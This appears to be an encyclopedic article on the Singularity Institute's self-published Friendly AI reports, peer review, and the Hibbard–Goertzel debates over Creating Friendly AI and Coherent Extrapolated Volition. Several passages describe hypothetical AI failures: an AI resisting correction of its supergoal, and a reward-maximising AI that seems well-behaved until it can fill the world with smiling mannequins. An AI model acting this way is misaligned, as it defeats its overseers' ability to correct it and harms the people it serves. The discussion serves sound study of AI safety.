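# The Singularity Institute's Self-Published Reports on Friendly AI and Decision Theory

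## The institute, its reports and what peer review does

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, is an American charity whose staff study what could happen if people build machines much more intelligent than themselves. Between 2001 and 2013 the institute published its main theoretical work on its own website without first sending it to outside referees. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, wrote the four reports that matter most here. In 2001 he set out a theory of "Friendly AI", his term for an AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, even after it has improved itself far beyond human ability. In 2004 he proposed that such an AI should aim at roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In 2010 he wrote about decision theory, the study of how an agent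 ought to choose between actions, and in 2013 about how quickly an AI could make itself smarter.

Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. (Some short biographies, such as Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, give 2001.) On its early tax forms, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". So the founders meant to build the AI themselves, and they intended the safety theory to be part of its design. In an announcement published as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the long-term plan was to design and teach the first AI to surpass humans, and thereby bring about the "Singularity", the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence.

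The Atkinses supplied the first money. From April 2001 the institute could also take tax-deductible donations from the public. Timelines dates the start of substantial support from Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, to a drive that ran from December 2005 to February 2006 and matched other people's donations up to $100,000. The New Statesman (2025), in a hostile piece about Yudkowsky, says that Thiel provided "early funding", which is accurate if "early" includes the institute's sixth year. The first two of the four reports were out by then.

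Yudkowsky was 21 when he published the 2001 report. He never attended college, as the science journalist John Horgan notes in his introduction to the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, and he worked at the institute rather than at a university. This background helps explain why he self-published his arguments, though it is not evidence for or against them. Academics need refereed papers to get hired and promoted, but Yudkowsky did not need a university to hire or promote him.

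In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. With the sale, the two sides agreed that the institute would change its name so that people would stop confusing them. MIRI (2013) gave further reasons in its notice of 30 January 2013. Researchers had told the institute that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and the staff were already moving towards more technical research.

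### The four reports

The longest report is *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Yudkowsky gives its release date as 15 June 2001, and his version history lists its size as 909 kilobytes. It first appeared as a set of web pages, and the PDF now in circulation has 278 numbered pages, including a long glossary and a list of frequently asked questions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is an essay of about 38 pages, labelled "current as of May 2004", that also first appeared as a web page.

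*Timeless Decision Theory*, by Yudkowsky (2010), looks much more like an academic monograph. It has about 115 pages, with two abstracts, numbered sections, footnotes and citations of the philosophers whose dispute he tries to settle. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* followed in 2013, shortly after the institute changed its name. It also appears in a book that collects Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the same subject.

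Only the 2013 report has a number. MIRI labels it "technical report 2013–1" in its list of publications and calls the other three "working papers". Nothing on the list from before 2013 has an institute report number, so the series seems to have started with this report, under the institute's new name. The number doesn't necessarily mean that the report was more formal than the others. Yudkowsky, talking to Horgan, called it "an old informal paper of mine", though he added that it was unfortunately still probably the best source on its question.

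The surviving PDFs of the first three reports are later editions, which the institute re-typeset with MIRI on the title page. This is why the reference list of a document from June 2001 includes a paper from 2002.

### Four ways to publish, and what a referee does

A self-published report here means a document that an organisation issues on its own website without needing approval from an outside editor or referee. Colleagues may well have read and criticised it before it was published, and the author can change it at any time.

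A preprint is a manuscript that its author deposits in a public archive, usually before or alongside submission to a journal. The archive's moderators check that the manuscript is on topic and looks like research, but they don't judge whether it is correct. The archive gives readers a dated record that a file on an institute's website does not. For example, it lists two versions of *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the paper that followed up the 2010 report, posted on 13 October 2017 and 22 May 2018.

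A chapter in an edited book needs the consent of the book's editors, who may also send it to outside specialists. If they do, it is a refereed chapter. How hard they press varies a great deal from book to book, and an author whom the editors invited usually has an easier time than a stranger would. Yudkowsky has published this way: he wrote two chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press brought out in 2008. A journal article normally faces the most formal version of the process, with an editor who can reject it outright and referees who can send it back for months of revision. (Computer science is a bit unusual in that refereed conference papers often count for as much as journal articles.)

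One piece of work can pass through these stages, as several on the institute's own list did. Report 2013–2, the one right after Yudkowsky's, was a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of proposed responses to catastrophic risk from AI, and it later appeared in the journal *Physica Scripta*. Nate Soares's "The Value Learning Problem" started as technical report 2015–4, then became a workshop paper and, in 2018, a book chapter. MIRI lists no refereed version of any of Yudkowsky's four reports.

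The institute's self-published reports did not go through peer review, in which independent specialists, usually anonymous, assess a text before a journal, conference or edited book accepts it. An editor picks two or three people who work on the subject. Each reads the manuscript and writes a report recommending acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor decides.

Referees first check whether someone has already made the argument, perhaps under another name. They also check whether the author has read earlier work on the problem and represents it accurately. A referee would probably have criticized *Creating Friendly AI* for its use of earlier work. The report is 278 pages long, but its reference list has only twenty entries. Six are science fiction or fantasy, and just one is a research paper from an AI journal. The 2010 report would have fared better, since Yudkowsky starts from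 the philosophers Robert Nozick, Allan Gibbard and William Harper and quotes Nozick at length.

Referees also look for errors, such as a step that doesn't follow, a term that changes meaning halfway through, or an overlooked counterexample. They tend to complain about length and obscurity too, which would have been a concern with at least two of the four reports.

Referees cannot certify that a paper is true. They are unpaid, have perhaps a day or two for the work, and seldom redo a long calculation, so wrong papers get through. Good papers also get rejected, sometimes because they attack an assumption that the referee shares with the rest of the field. Referees themselves distinguish a paper's fit with a field from its correctness. In the blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, a decision theorist took the rare step of publishing his own referee report on the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares.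 He wanted to explain why their account has trouble getting a hearing in academic philosophy. He also wanted to explain why he thinks it is wrong, which he called "a separate point".

Research organisations have long issued numbered in-house reports, and the format isn't a sign of poor work. The references in *Creating Friendly AI* include report LA-602 from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in which Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and a colleague examined in 1946 whether a nuclear bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. *AI risk bibliography (draft)* includes a 1959 IBM lecture numbered RC-115. The University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose researchers worked on many of the same questions as Yudkowsky, also had a series, and its *Publications* lists Stuart Armstrong's "Utility indifference" as Technical Report 2010-1. The number on such a report shows who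 issued it and where it falls in the series, but to judge its quality one has to read it or find someone competent who has.

### Goals, expected utility and the intelligence explosion

All four reports lean on a few ideas that were standard, or at least familiar, before Yudkowsky wrote.

*Utility* is a number for how much an agent prefers an outcome. It needn't be money or pleasure; a higher number just means that the agent would rather have that outcome. Since an agent seldom knows for sure what an action will lead to, it needs a way to weigh the possibilities, and the usual one is *expected utility*: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if you take the action, and add up the results. Yudkowsky has an example about leaving early for the airport, which works well with some invented figures. Say that leaving half an hour early costs 30 units of utility for certain,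 while leaving at the last minute costs nothing unless there is a delay (10% likely), in which case you miss the flight and lose 600:

- Leave early: 1.0 × (−30) = −30
- Leave late: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−600) = −60

The first number is higher, so you leave early, even though nine times out of ten you'll have wasted half an hour. Nearly everyone in decision theory accepts some version of this sum. They disagree about what "its probability if you take the action" means when someone has predicted your choice in advance. The 2010 report addresses this disagreement.

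A *goal system* is the part of an AI that represents its goals and ranks actions by them. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a *supergoal*, which the system pursues for its own sake, from a *subgoal*, which it pursues only because it predicts that the subgoal will serve a supergoal. Opening the car door is a subgoal of getting into the car, which is a subgoal of driving to work. He uses "desirability" for what economists call utility, and an event inherits desirability from what it is predicted to lead to. In his worked example, doing action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A inherits 83% of that difference, or 12.29. If the difference drops to 10.06, the event's value automatically falls to 8.35. A mistake in a supergoal spreads to everything below it in the same way.

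The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an *intelligence explosion* in 1965, before the institute existed, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", a chapter in the book series *Advances in Computers*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes this as a positive feedback loop.

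Good's argument gives a reason to expect the loop to start, but it doesn't settle how far the loop would run. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) say that every improvement makes the AI better at finding more, but the easiest improvements get used up first. Yudkowsky simplified this for Horgan by supposing that each self-improvement lets the AI find another one *k* times as large. If *k* stays at one half, the gains go 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and never add up to more than 2, so the process levels off. If *k* stays at 1.5, the improvement ten rounds after the first is about 58 times as large. In practice, *k* would presumably change along the way, and nobody has measured it.

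For Friendly AI, though, the mere possibility of the second case constrains the design. In 2001 Yudkowsky ruled out any safety measure that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, arguing that it might work well for a while but would then fail completely.

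## How the 2001 report circulated and who answered it

*Creating Friendly AI* began as a digression. In September 2000 Yudkowsky paused work on "Coding a Transhuman AI", his long document on how to build a machine smarter than people, to write a "small subpaper" on making such a machine friendly. By the following April the subpaper was more than twice as long as the rest of the document, at 740 kilobytes against 360, as Yudkowsky (2001) admitted in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*

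Yudkowsky sent that message on 18 April 2001 to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. It announced an "open commentary" version for "the academic and futurist communities", ahead of an official launch. He asked readers to check the list of frequently asked questions before writing in, since the institute had already heard many objections. The request is reasonable for a 740-kilobyte text, but it leaves critics to establish that nothing in the text already answers their objections.

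### Eight weeks of open comment

Yudkowsky printed a version history at the back of the report:

| Date (2001) | Version | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | 0.2 | 187K | Online, with no link from the institute's site |
| 14 February | 0.3 | 363K | Large additions, still no link |
| 21 March | 0.4 | 437K | One more chapter, still no link |
| 9 April | 0.9a | 744K | "Vast amounts of new material", still no link |
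| 18 April | 0.9 | 748K | Open commentary begins |
| 24 April | 0.9.01 | not given | Printable copy, "minor suggested bugfixes" |
| 18 May | 0.9.02 | 782K | Split from the older document |
| 7 June | 0.9.03 | 822K | Fixes and renamed sections; not uploaded |
| 10 June | 0.9.04 | 860K | More fixes and a new section; not uploaded |
| 12 June | 0.9.05 | 909K | Additions to several sections |
| 15 June | 1.0 | 909K | Official launch |

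The revision history shows when the text changed but gives little indication of why. Only the 24 April entry mentions suggestions, and it doesn't name the readers who made them or describe their objections. The history also doesn't show whether Yudkowsky fixed any serious mistakes that readers found in May.

Yudkowsky kept the two drafts of early June offline, so outsiders had the 782-kilobyte version until 12 June. The launch version is 127 kilobytes larger so, judging by file size, the public had about three days to comment on roughly a seventh of the report. The rest was available for longer, but comments still depended on who chose to read it. Volunteers are quite good at spotting confusing passages and common objections, but nobody had assigned the hard chapters to a specialist.

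The invitation also circulated among a few overlapping groups. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, carried the call for comments on its news page as *Friendly AI now open for commentary*. The post lists Yudkowsky as a Foresight Senior Associate and includes his offer to discuss the paper at Foresight's gathering that weekend. Foresight also gave the title of Senior Associate to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose website KurzweilAI.net published the Singularity Institute's short introduction on 3 May.

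That introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), illustrates one idea from the report with an AI whose fixed supergoal is to paint cars green. If the factory switches to red, the AI will resist any change to its goal, because a future self that wants red cars would paint fewer green ones. As a remedy, the introduction proposes an AI that treats its supergoal as probably right but open to correction.

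Much of the later argument took place on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had started. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the most startling kinds of future technology. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant remembers the list splitting off from the Extropians so that people could discuss such things coherently. The list gave Yudkowsky readers who knew the subject, but most had joined because they already took his premises seriously.

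Alongside version 1.0, the institute (SIAI) released the much shorter *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, a numbered list of recommendations for AI projects.

### Wired and the missing code

Wired's news site ran McCullagh's (2001) story, *Making HAL Your Pal*, at two in the morning, Pacific time, on 19 April, about fifteen hours after the Extropians announcement. The story was mostly about Yudkowsky himself: his age, his lack of schooling, his SAT score and his belief that he could save the world. McCullagh also asked AI researchers what they thought. One, whom he didn't name, answered, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, said that making a system reasonably intelligent was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy.

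Neither comment addresses the design, and neither researcher had much time to read the report unless McCullagh had shown them an earlier copy. Their comments resemble an editor's decision to reject a paper without review. Halevy's view of the difficulty was also less hostile than it looks, since *What is Friendly AI?* makes almost the same estimate, that friendliness would take little effort compared with building the AI. Unlike him, the institute wanted to start at once.

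In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, sent the same day, Yudkowsky (2001) complained to McCullagh that the article described none of the ideas. He wrote that he had no degree and relied on people looking at his work "and seeing that it is good". He didn't object to the hostile quotation, and he accepted that a distinguished scientist's scorn neither proves nor disproves a theory. He added that the institute had no code because it was still asking for the money to write some, and that it had always said so.

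Some Extropians sided with the anonymous researcher. Tymes (2001), who had earlier offered to help build part of Yudkowsky's plan, agreed with another member that it would take working software to convince people. He wanted notes detailed enough for someone other than Yudkowsky to build the system. The report would not have met this standard, which is stricter than the one most referees apply to a theoretical paper.

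### The two endorsements

Version 1.0 opens with praise from two people. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and chief technology officer of Webmind, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". K. Eric Drexler, author of the nanotechnology book *Engines of Creation*, wrote that the institute had begun to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future".

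An endorsement is some evidence that a knowledgeable person has looked at a text and doesn't mind being associated with it. But authors print the praise and leave out the reservations, and neither of these two sentences is a claim that the design would work.

Neither man was a stranger either. Drexler chaired the Foresight Institute, and two of his books are among the report's twenty references. Goertzel had been discussing Friendly AI with Yudkowsky on SL4 before the report came out. Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, a message from that time, that they were putting off a deeper discussion until he had read the newly released documents on Webmind's design and Goertzel had read the still unpublished section on Friendly AI.

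In January 2001, well before the launch, Goertzel told Yudkowsky that AIs might well end up indifferent to humans, even if their programmers had made them warm and friendly at the start (Goertzel, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, 2001). Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel's copy had only a quick summary of how the system worked.

Goertzel remained unconvinced after reading the full version. In a May 2002 essay, he called Yudkowsky's arrangement of goals "an intrinsically unworkable scheme" (Goertzel 2002). He argued that minds tend to put abstract concepts at the top and let them control more concrete ones. Because "be good to humans" is rather concrete, he thought an AI that kept rewriting itself would probably rearrange its values and might lose that one. He preferred to wire in abstract values, such as creating new and diverse patterns, and to teach the AI kindness to humans as a lower-level value.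 He admitted that his picture of the mind was only a hypothesis and that nobody could calculate the odds.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, answered that Goertzel had confused the hierarchy of concepts with the hierarchy of goals. Concepts can be ordered from abstract to concrete, but an agent's top goals don't have to be its most abstract ones. People's goals mostly concern things at a middle level of abstraction, which are easy to picture and act on. This seems a good reply to the argument about abstraction, but it does little to address Goertzel's broader worry that self-modification might erode any goal.

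Goertzel's essay resembles a review that a referee might have written. Goertzel also praised the report, and his praise appears on its opening page and remains in the institute's re-typeset edition.

### Hibbard's four objections

Bill Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center and had written a book on superintelligent machines. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) makes four objections. He sent it to the SL4 mailing list and a second list about AI on 9 May 2003.

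The first was about politics. In the report, Yudkowsky had predicted that any AI regulations from Congress would be "completely unworkable". He trusted the brightest researchers, who he thought would probably work on the most advanced projects and be best able to handle the problem. Hibbard thought the researchers wouldn't choose the AIs' goals. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" owned by corporations and governments, which would design them to pursue profit or military and political power. He thought only a public movement, with laws and an agency to enforce them, could make these organisations protect everyone else.

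Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied the next day that the real danger was accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as well give it fair ones, while anyone else would probably destroy the world whatever their intentions, so there was "nothing to fight over". He then listed and rejected six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, including that AIs would not rapidly improve themselves and that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe. Hibbard wrote back on 11 May that he had never said several of these things, and certainly not that safe AI would be easy.

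In his answer, Yudkowsky did not show that someone able to give an AI fair values would want to. He found it "hard to believe" that anyone who had mastered the art would use it for something "so small and mean", but this was a guess about their character, and Hibbard's complaint was precisely that the institute trusted individuals' good intentions.

Hibbard's second objection was that the *Guidelines* rely on undefined words. Recommendation 4 depends on "valid" and "good", recommendation 5 on "programmers' intentions", and recommendation 7 on "mistaken". He also looked for rigorous standards in the long report and found none. A company could therefore interpret the words to suit itself.

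Hibbard's third point was about timing. The report's full definition of friendliness requires the AI to separate what all humans share from what varies between them, and to work out an altruistic morality from the result. Hibbard argued that only a superintelligence could do this, so something else has to guide the AI while it is learning, and the report leaves that to the programmers.

Yudkowsky conceded most of this. "Yes, I know," he wrote about the undefined terms, and he called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete". He thought a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory input, and computations the AI knows how to perform, and he found it alarming that he didn't have one. He also agreed that the theory needed to specify how to teach the AI, though he thought a young AI shouldn't be acting in the world anyway. But he denied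 that better definitions would restrain a hostile company, since he had written the guidelines for people who wanted to follow them.

Another SL4 member, Schoon (2003), defended the design as it stood. He argued that an AI that understands why it has its values could reconstruct them if something corrupted them, whereas an AI with values "carved in stone" could not. Hibbard answered that values can only be derived from other values. To decide that it holds a value for the "right reasons", the AI already needs some standard of rightness, and the institute had left that standard undefined. This is a strong objection, and making the AI more intelligent wouldn't remove it.

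Hibbard's fourth objection was that Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent updates probabilities as evidence comes in, isn't enough to produce intelligence without sensory experience and *reinforcement learning*, or learning from reward. Yudkowsky took him to be proposing a non-Bayesian kind of reasoning and compared it to a perpetual motion machine. Hibbard said he had instead meant that because the institute's account of intelligence was incomplete, its safety rules included things any intelligent system would do anyway, such as modelling how it came to exist.

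### Happiness as the reward

On 26 May Yudkowsky asked for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the odds. He said no supporter of regulation had yet met this challenge. Three days later Hibbard proposed that any machine that learns and can perform at least *N* operations per second must have human happiness as its only initial reward. He guessed that *N* might be 10<sup>15</sup> and allowed exemptions for harmless uses. To enforce the rule he suggested inspectors inside design teams, chips that stop working in large uncertified clusters, and international treaties. It was a serious answer, but its threshold is out of date because a single data-centre AI chip can now reach it.

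The AI's reward would come from a separate program, which experts in human behaviour would first train to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. The AI would then learn which actions lead to more reward. Hibbard compared this to the way a baby's love for its mother starts from warmth, milk and smiles and grows into something much richer.

Yudkowsky objected that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy the rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". If the reward counts happy faces, one quintillion mannequins would score about 160 million times as high as the human population of 2003. The AI would seem well-behaved until it had the power to make the mannequins, so testing it beforehand wouldn't reveal the problem.

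Hibbard replied on 30 May that an intelligent mind predicts long-term effects and would learn that drugs don't make people happy for long. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This doesn't meet the objection, because foresight helps the AI get whatever the recogniser rewards. If the recogniser accepts mannequins, an AI with more foresight will be better at filling the world with them.

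In the same message, he made the better point that Yudkowsky's argument works against any value defined by something observable. The institute had avoided this problem only by leaving its own supergoal undefined. By the end of the month, each man had found a serious flaw in the other's proposal but had not fixed the one in his own.

### An argument without an editor

On the undefined terms, the exchange did what a referee's report is supposed to do. An informed outsider read the long report as well as the summary, identified the terms the report depended on, and got the author to admit that he couldn't yet define them. Anyone could also read both sides of the exchange, which is seldom possible with refereed work.

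It came almost two years after the launch, though, and nobody had the authority to act on it. An editor could have told Yudkowsky to define "valid" or claim less, and told Hibbard to answer the point about mannequins. The version history stops at 1.0, so a reader who downloaded the report wouldn't learn of the concession. Hibbard later had some reason to feel heard, since his *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) credited Yudkowsky's next theory with removing the undefined terms.

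Goertzel thought the underlying disagreement between the two sides was about speed. In a comment Hibbard quoted on 26 May, Goertzel suggested that regulation and "careful peer review" could matter if AI arrived gradually, but would be much less relevant if one project had a sudden insight and its AI then improved itself very quickly. He expected something in between, which he didn't find reassuring.

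The quarrel resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky was writing a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* that used Hibbard's happiness proposal as an example of a fatal mistake. Hibbard (2006) complained that the draft tied his idea to somebody else's failed neural network, assumed that his recogniser would be stupid, and ignored his newer work. Yudkowsky (2006) explained that the book's editors had asked him to quote specific people. He had picked Hibbard because Hibbard had published the idea in what Yudkowsky called a peer-reviewed AI journal (it was a computer-graphics periodical), whereas other people had made the same mistake only in conversation or in e-mails. He said nobody expects "emails composed in thirty minutes" to meet the standards of a journal paper.

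In the 2006 exchange, Yudkowsky offered Hibbard a footnote. He also said that he no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*, and called it "a legitimate example of what not to do". *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2012), a chapter in an academic book, includes a footnote that directs readers to Hibbard's response and describes Hibbard's revised proposal, in which people's agreement keeps correcting the AI's idea of happiness.

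## Coherent Extrapolated Volition (2004): what a Friendly AI should aim at

In 2003 Hibbard complained that the institute left its AI's supergoal undefined. A year later Yudkowsky proposed one in an essay titled "Collective Volition", which he posted on the SL4 group's wiki. He announced it in a short notice, which Foresight Institute published as *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004). In the notice he wrote that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the whole human species was okay with the plan and go ahead. He was presumably joking, though the institute still intended to build the AI. The surviving edition of the essay has the later title *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, usually shortened to CEV.

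"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposes, roughly, that the AI should do what people would want if they understood their situation better and were better people by their own standards, and act only where they would agree.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it's in box B. A helper who knows this could tell Fred, open both boxes, or just hand him box B. Handing over box A because Fred asked for it wouldn't help him much. Yudkowsky calls taking box A Fred's *decision* and having box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

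In this case, a single fact separates Fred's decision from his volition. Suppose instead that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is how to write a Friendly AI. He would need years of education before he could answer. That education would change him, and with slightly different luck he might write a different program. Yet some of his present wishes already bear on the question. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that turns the solar system into paperclips.

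Yudkowsky calls the procedure for getting from a person to a volition a *dynamic*. It would start with a model of Fred's mind, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, add what the AI knows about the world, and do "something complicated", which the essay doesn't explain, to produce an estimate of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky warns that calling a program a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" proves nothing about what it does, since someone could give that name to a program that imagines Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of his leaves.

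CEV is what humankind would wish under four changed conditions. The condition that we *knew more* covers the diamond example. The condition that we *thought faster* also covers thinking better. Yudkowsky illustrates it with someone who plans to reach a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week of thought would see, and prefer, a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

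Most of the moral improvement in the extrapolation comes from the next condition, that we *were more the people we wished we were*. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he just hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate, a wish that would deepen over the years. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The AI corrects Fred by Fred's own standard. Without this restriction, the programmers could use the clause to replace his morals with theirs. The AI still has to work out which of Fred's attitudes he really stands by, which is easy in this example because Yudkowsky stipulates that the nicer one would win.

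Finally, the AI should work out what people would wish if they *had grown up farther together*. Someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would develop in odd directions, so the AI also has to predict how people would influence each other. If Fred would rather one of his desires didn't count towards his volition, the AI leaves it out.

### When the AI would act

An extrapolation can be unreliable in several ways. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain your volition to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would readily agree with it. At a medium distance, it would seem obvious, but only after a long education.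 At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

Yudkowsky then defines *coherence* as strong agreement between many people's volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It is not a head count. A "minor, muddled preference" held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. He gives no formula, but multiplying each group's size by its strength of feeling and its clarity would produce this result. With some invented scores:

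- The 60%: 60 × 0.3 (strength) × 0.4 (clarity) = 7.2
- The 10%: 10 × 0.9 (strength) × 0.9 (clarity) = 8.1

The minority narrowly wins. This sum requires a way to compare how strongly two people feel about something. Economists have long argued about such comparisons, and the essay doesn't offer a method for making them.

Blocking an outcome takes less agreement than bringing one about, because forbidding a narrow set of futures leaves nearly all the others open, whereas steering towards one closes the others off. Spread, muddle and distance therefore weaken the case for bringing about an outcome more than the case for blocking one. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our incomprehensible distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on this basis, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that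 exist.

The rule is appealing, but which side of it some cases fall on depends on how they are described. Yudkowsky wanted humanity to be rid of ageing. An AI that ended ageing would block billions of deaths, but it would also steer everyone into one particular future.

If people's volitions turn out to be too chaotic to predict, the young AI must leave the question open rather than guess, and either call a programmer or shut itself down.

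### An initial dynamic

Yudkowsky called CEV an *initial dynamic*, a procedure that runs first and works out what humanity would want to run next. He did not mean it to govern forever. Its successor might be a better way of extrapolating volitions, a constitution, or something that isn't an AI at all. The programmers therefore don't have to get everything right at the first attempt, but their first version must work well enough to determine what humanity would want next, which is very hard.

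Yudkowsky tried to keep his own picture of a good future out of the design. In that picture, an AI sets a few background rules, simple enough for people to learn, and doesn't manage the details of anyone's life. He labeled such ideas "a Nice Place to Live". He left them out because they were guesses, they added complexity, and a rule built in from the start might be hard to remove later.

Partway through the essay, Yudkowsky declared it "already obsolete" after only two days. He had noticed that his rules about coherence were also guesses about what would make a nice place to live. If every change requires a compromise between all the volitions, then so does a change to the rule requiring compromise, and humanity could get stuck with the programmers' first draft. He now wanted a sufficiently strong majority to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic. He left the old passage in place to show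 that he was still working on the problem, and added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

In this outburst, he withdrew only his assumption that the AI must start out with the 60-against-10 rule and the rule favouring "no". He did not disown CEV, though some later readers have taken it that way. The change was still substantial, because a minority depends on those two rules for protection from everyone else.

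### Why all of humanity

Yudkowsky criticized people who wanted to give an AI what he called "Four Great Moral Principles". He argued that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that an AI designed around only ten of them will override the rest, for instance by keeping people safe at the expense of their liberty. Morality also changes. Many Americans alive in 2004 could remember when black passengers had to sit at the back of the bus, and Yudkowsky asked which ordinary practices of his own time would look as bad in a few years. If programmers wrote the morality of their day into an AI, they would also preserve its mistakes.

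This reason for extrapolating from somebody does not explain why everybody should be included. To argue for including everybody, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a Friendly AI and humble enough to fear their own errors. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing one. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't. The most they can hope for is that he will look beyond his present opinions to what he would think if he knew more, and include the rest of the world in the extrapolation. If they think this is good advice for someone who is fundamentally mistaken, they should take it themselves, since they might be mistaken too. Yudkowsky said that he followed it for that reason.

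The argument is most persuasive to people who already doubt themselves. A programmer who is certain of a revelation can reply that only the atheist is mistaken, so only the atheist needs the advice. Yudkowsky conceded something close to this when he wrote that he didn't know whether two cautious projects would still find something to fight over.

Some readers wanted the AI to serve each person's volition separately. Yudkowsky replied that a collective system could vote to become an individual one, but a system of separate individuals could not become collective. He also worried that if an AI faithfully extrapolated only the mind of a six-month-old, the result might never become recognisably human, because the idea that babies should grow into people comes from their parents and genes.

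Christian Rovner, a reader with libertarian sympathies, still worried that a bloc of 80% of humanity might disenfranchise the other 20%. Yudkowsky agreed that nothing in CEV rules this out. He would not add a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong, and because imposing his own list would amount to taking over the world. His safeguard was a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no but could not change it.

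The drawback of this safeguard is that a Last Judge might veto a future that is better than our own. An abolitionist of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might similarly be glad that slavery was gone but recoil from interracial marriage. Yudkowsky allowed the programmers to shut the AI down but not to steer the outcome. They could try perhaps three definitions of volition, which would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three).

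### Revision in public

Yudkowsky listed three requirements for Friendly AI and thought the hardest was designing a framework for specifying the goal that wouldn't "automatically wipe out the human species". He considered keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself relatively straightforward in theory. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* addresses the remaining requirement, choosing something nice for the AI to do, which he placed about midway in difficulty. He wrote about it because he felt a duty to describe his plans, and he warned readers that it was dangerously fun to argue about.

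He also tried to charge for that fun. Anyone who wanted to argue on SL4 about what a CEV would decide had to donate to the institute: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. Pointing out problems remained free, but he promised to bill anyone who disguised speculation as a problem. But one obvious way to criticise a method for making decisions is to ask what it would decide, as Rovner did with the objection about the 80%.

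The essay has no bibliography. Yudkowsky credits Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Diaspora* with starting him on the idea, and he doesn't mention the philosophers who had defended "ideal adviser" theories, on which what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would recommend. (Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, described how differently the essay would have read if a journal had published it, and academics did eventually restate the proposal in their own terms.)

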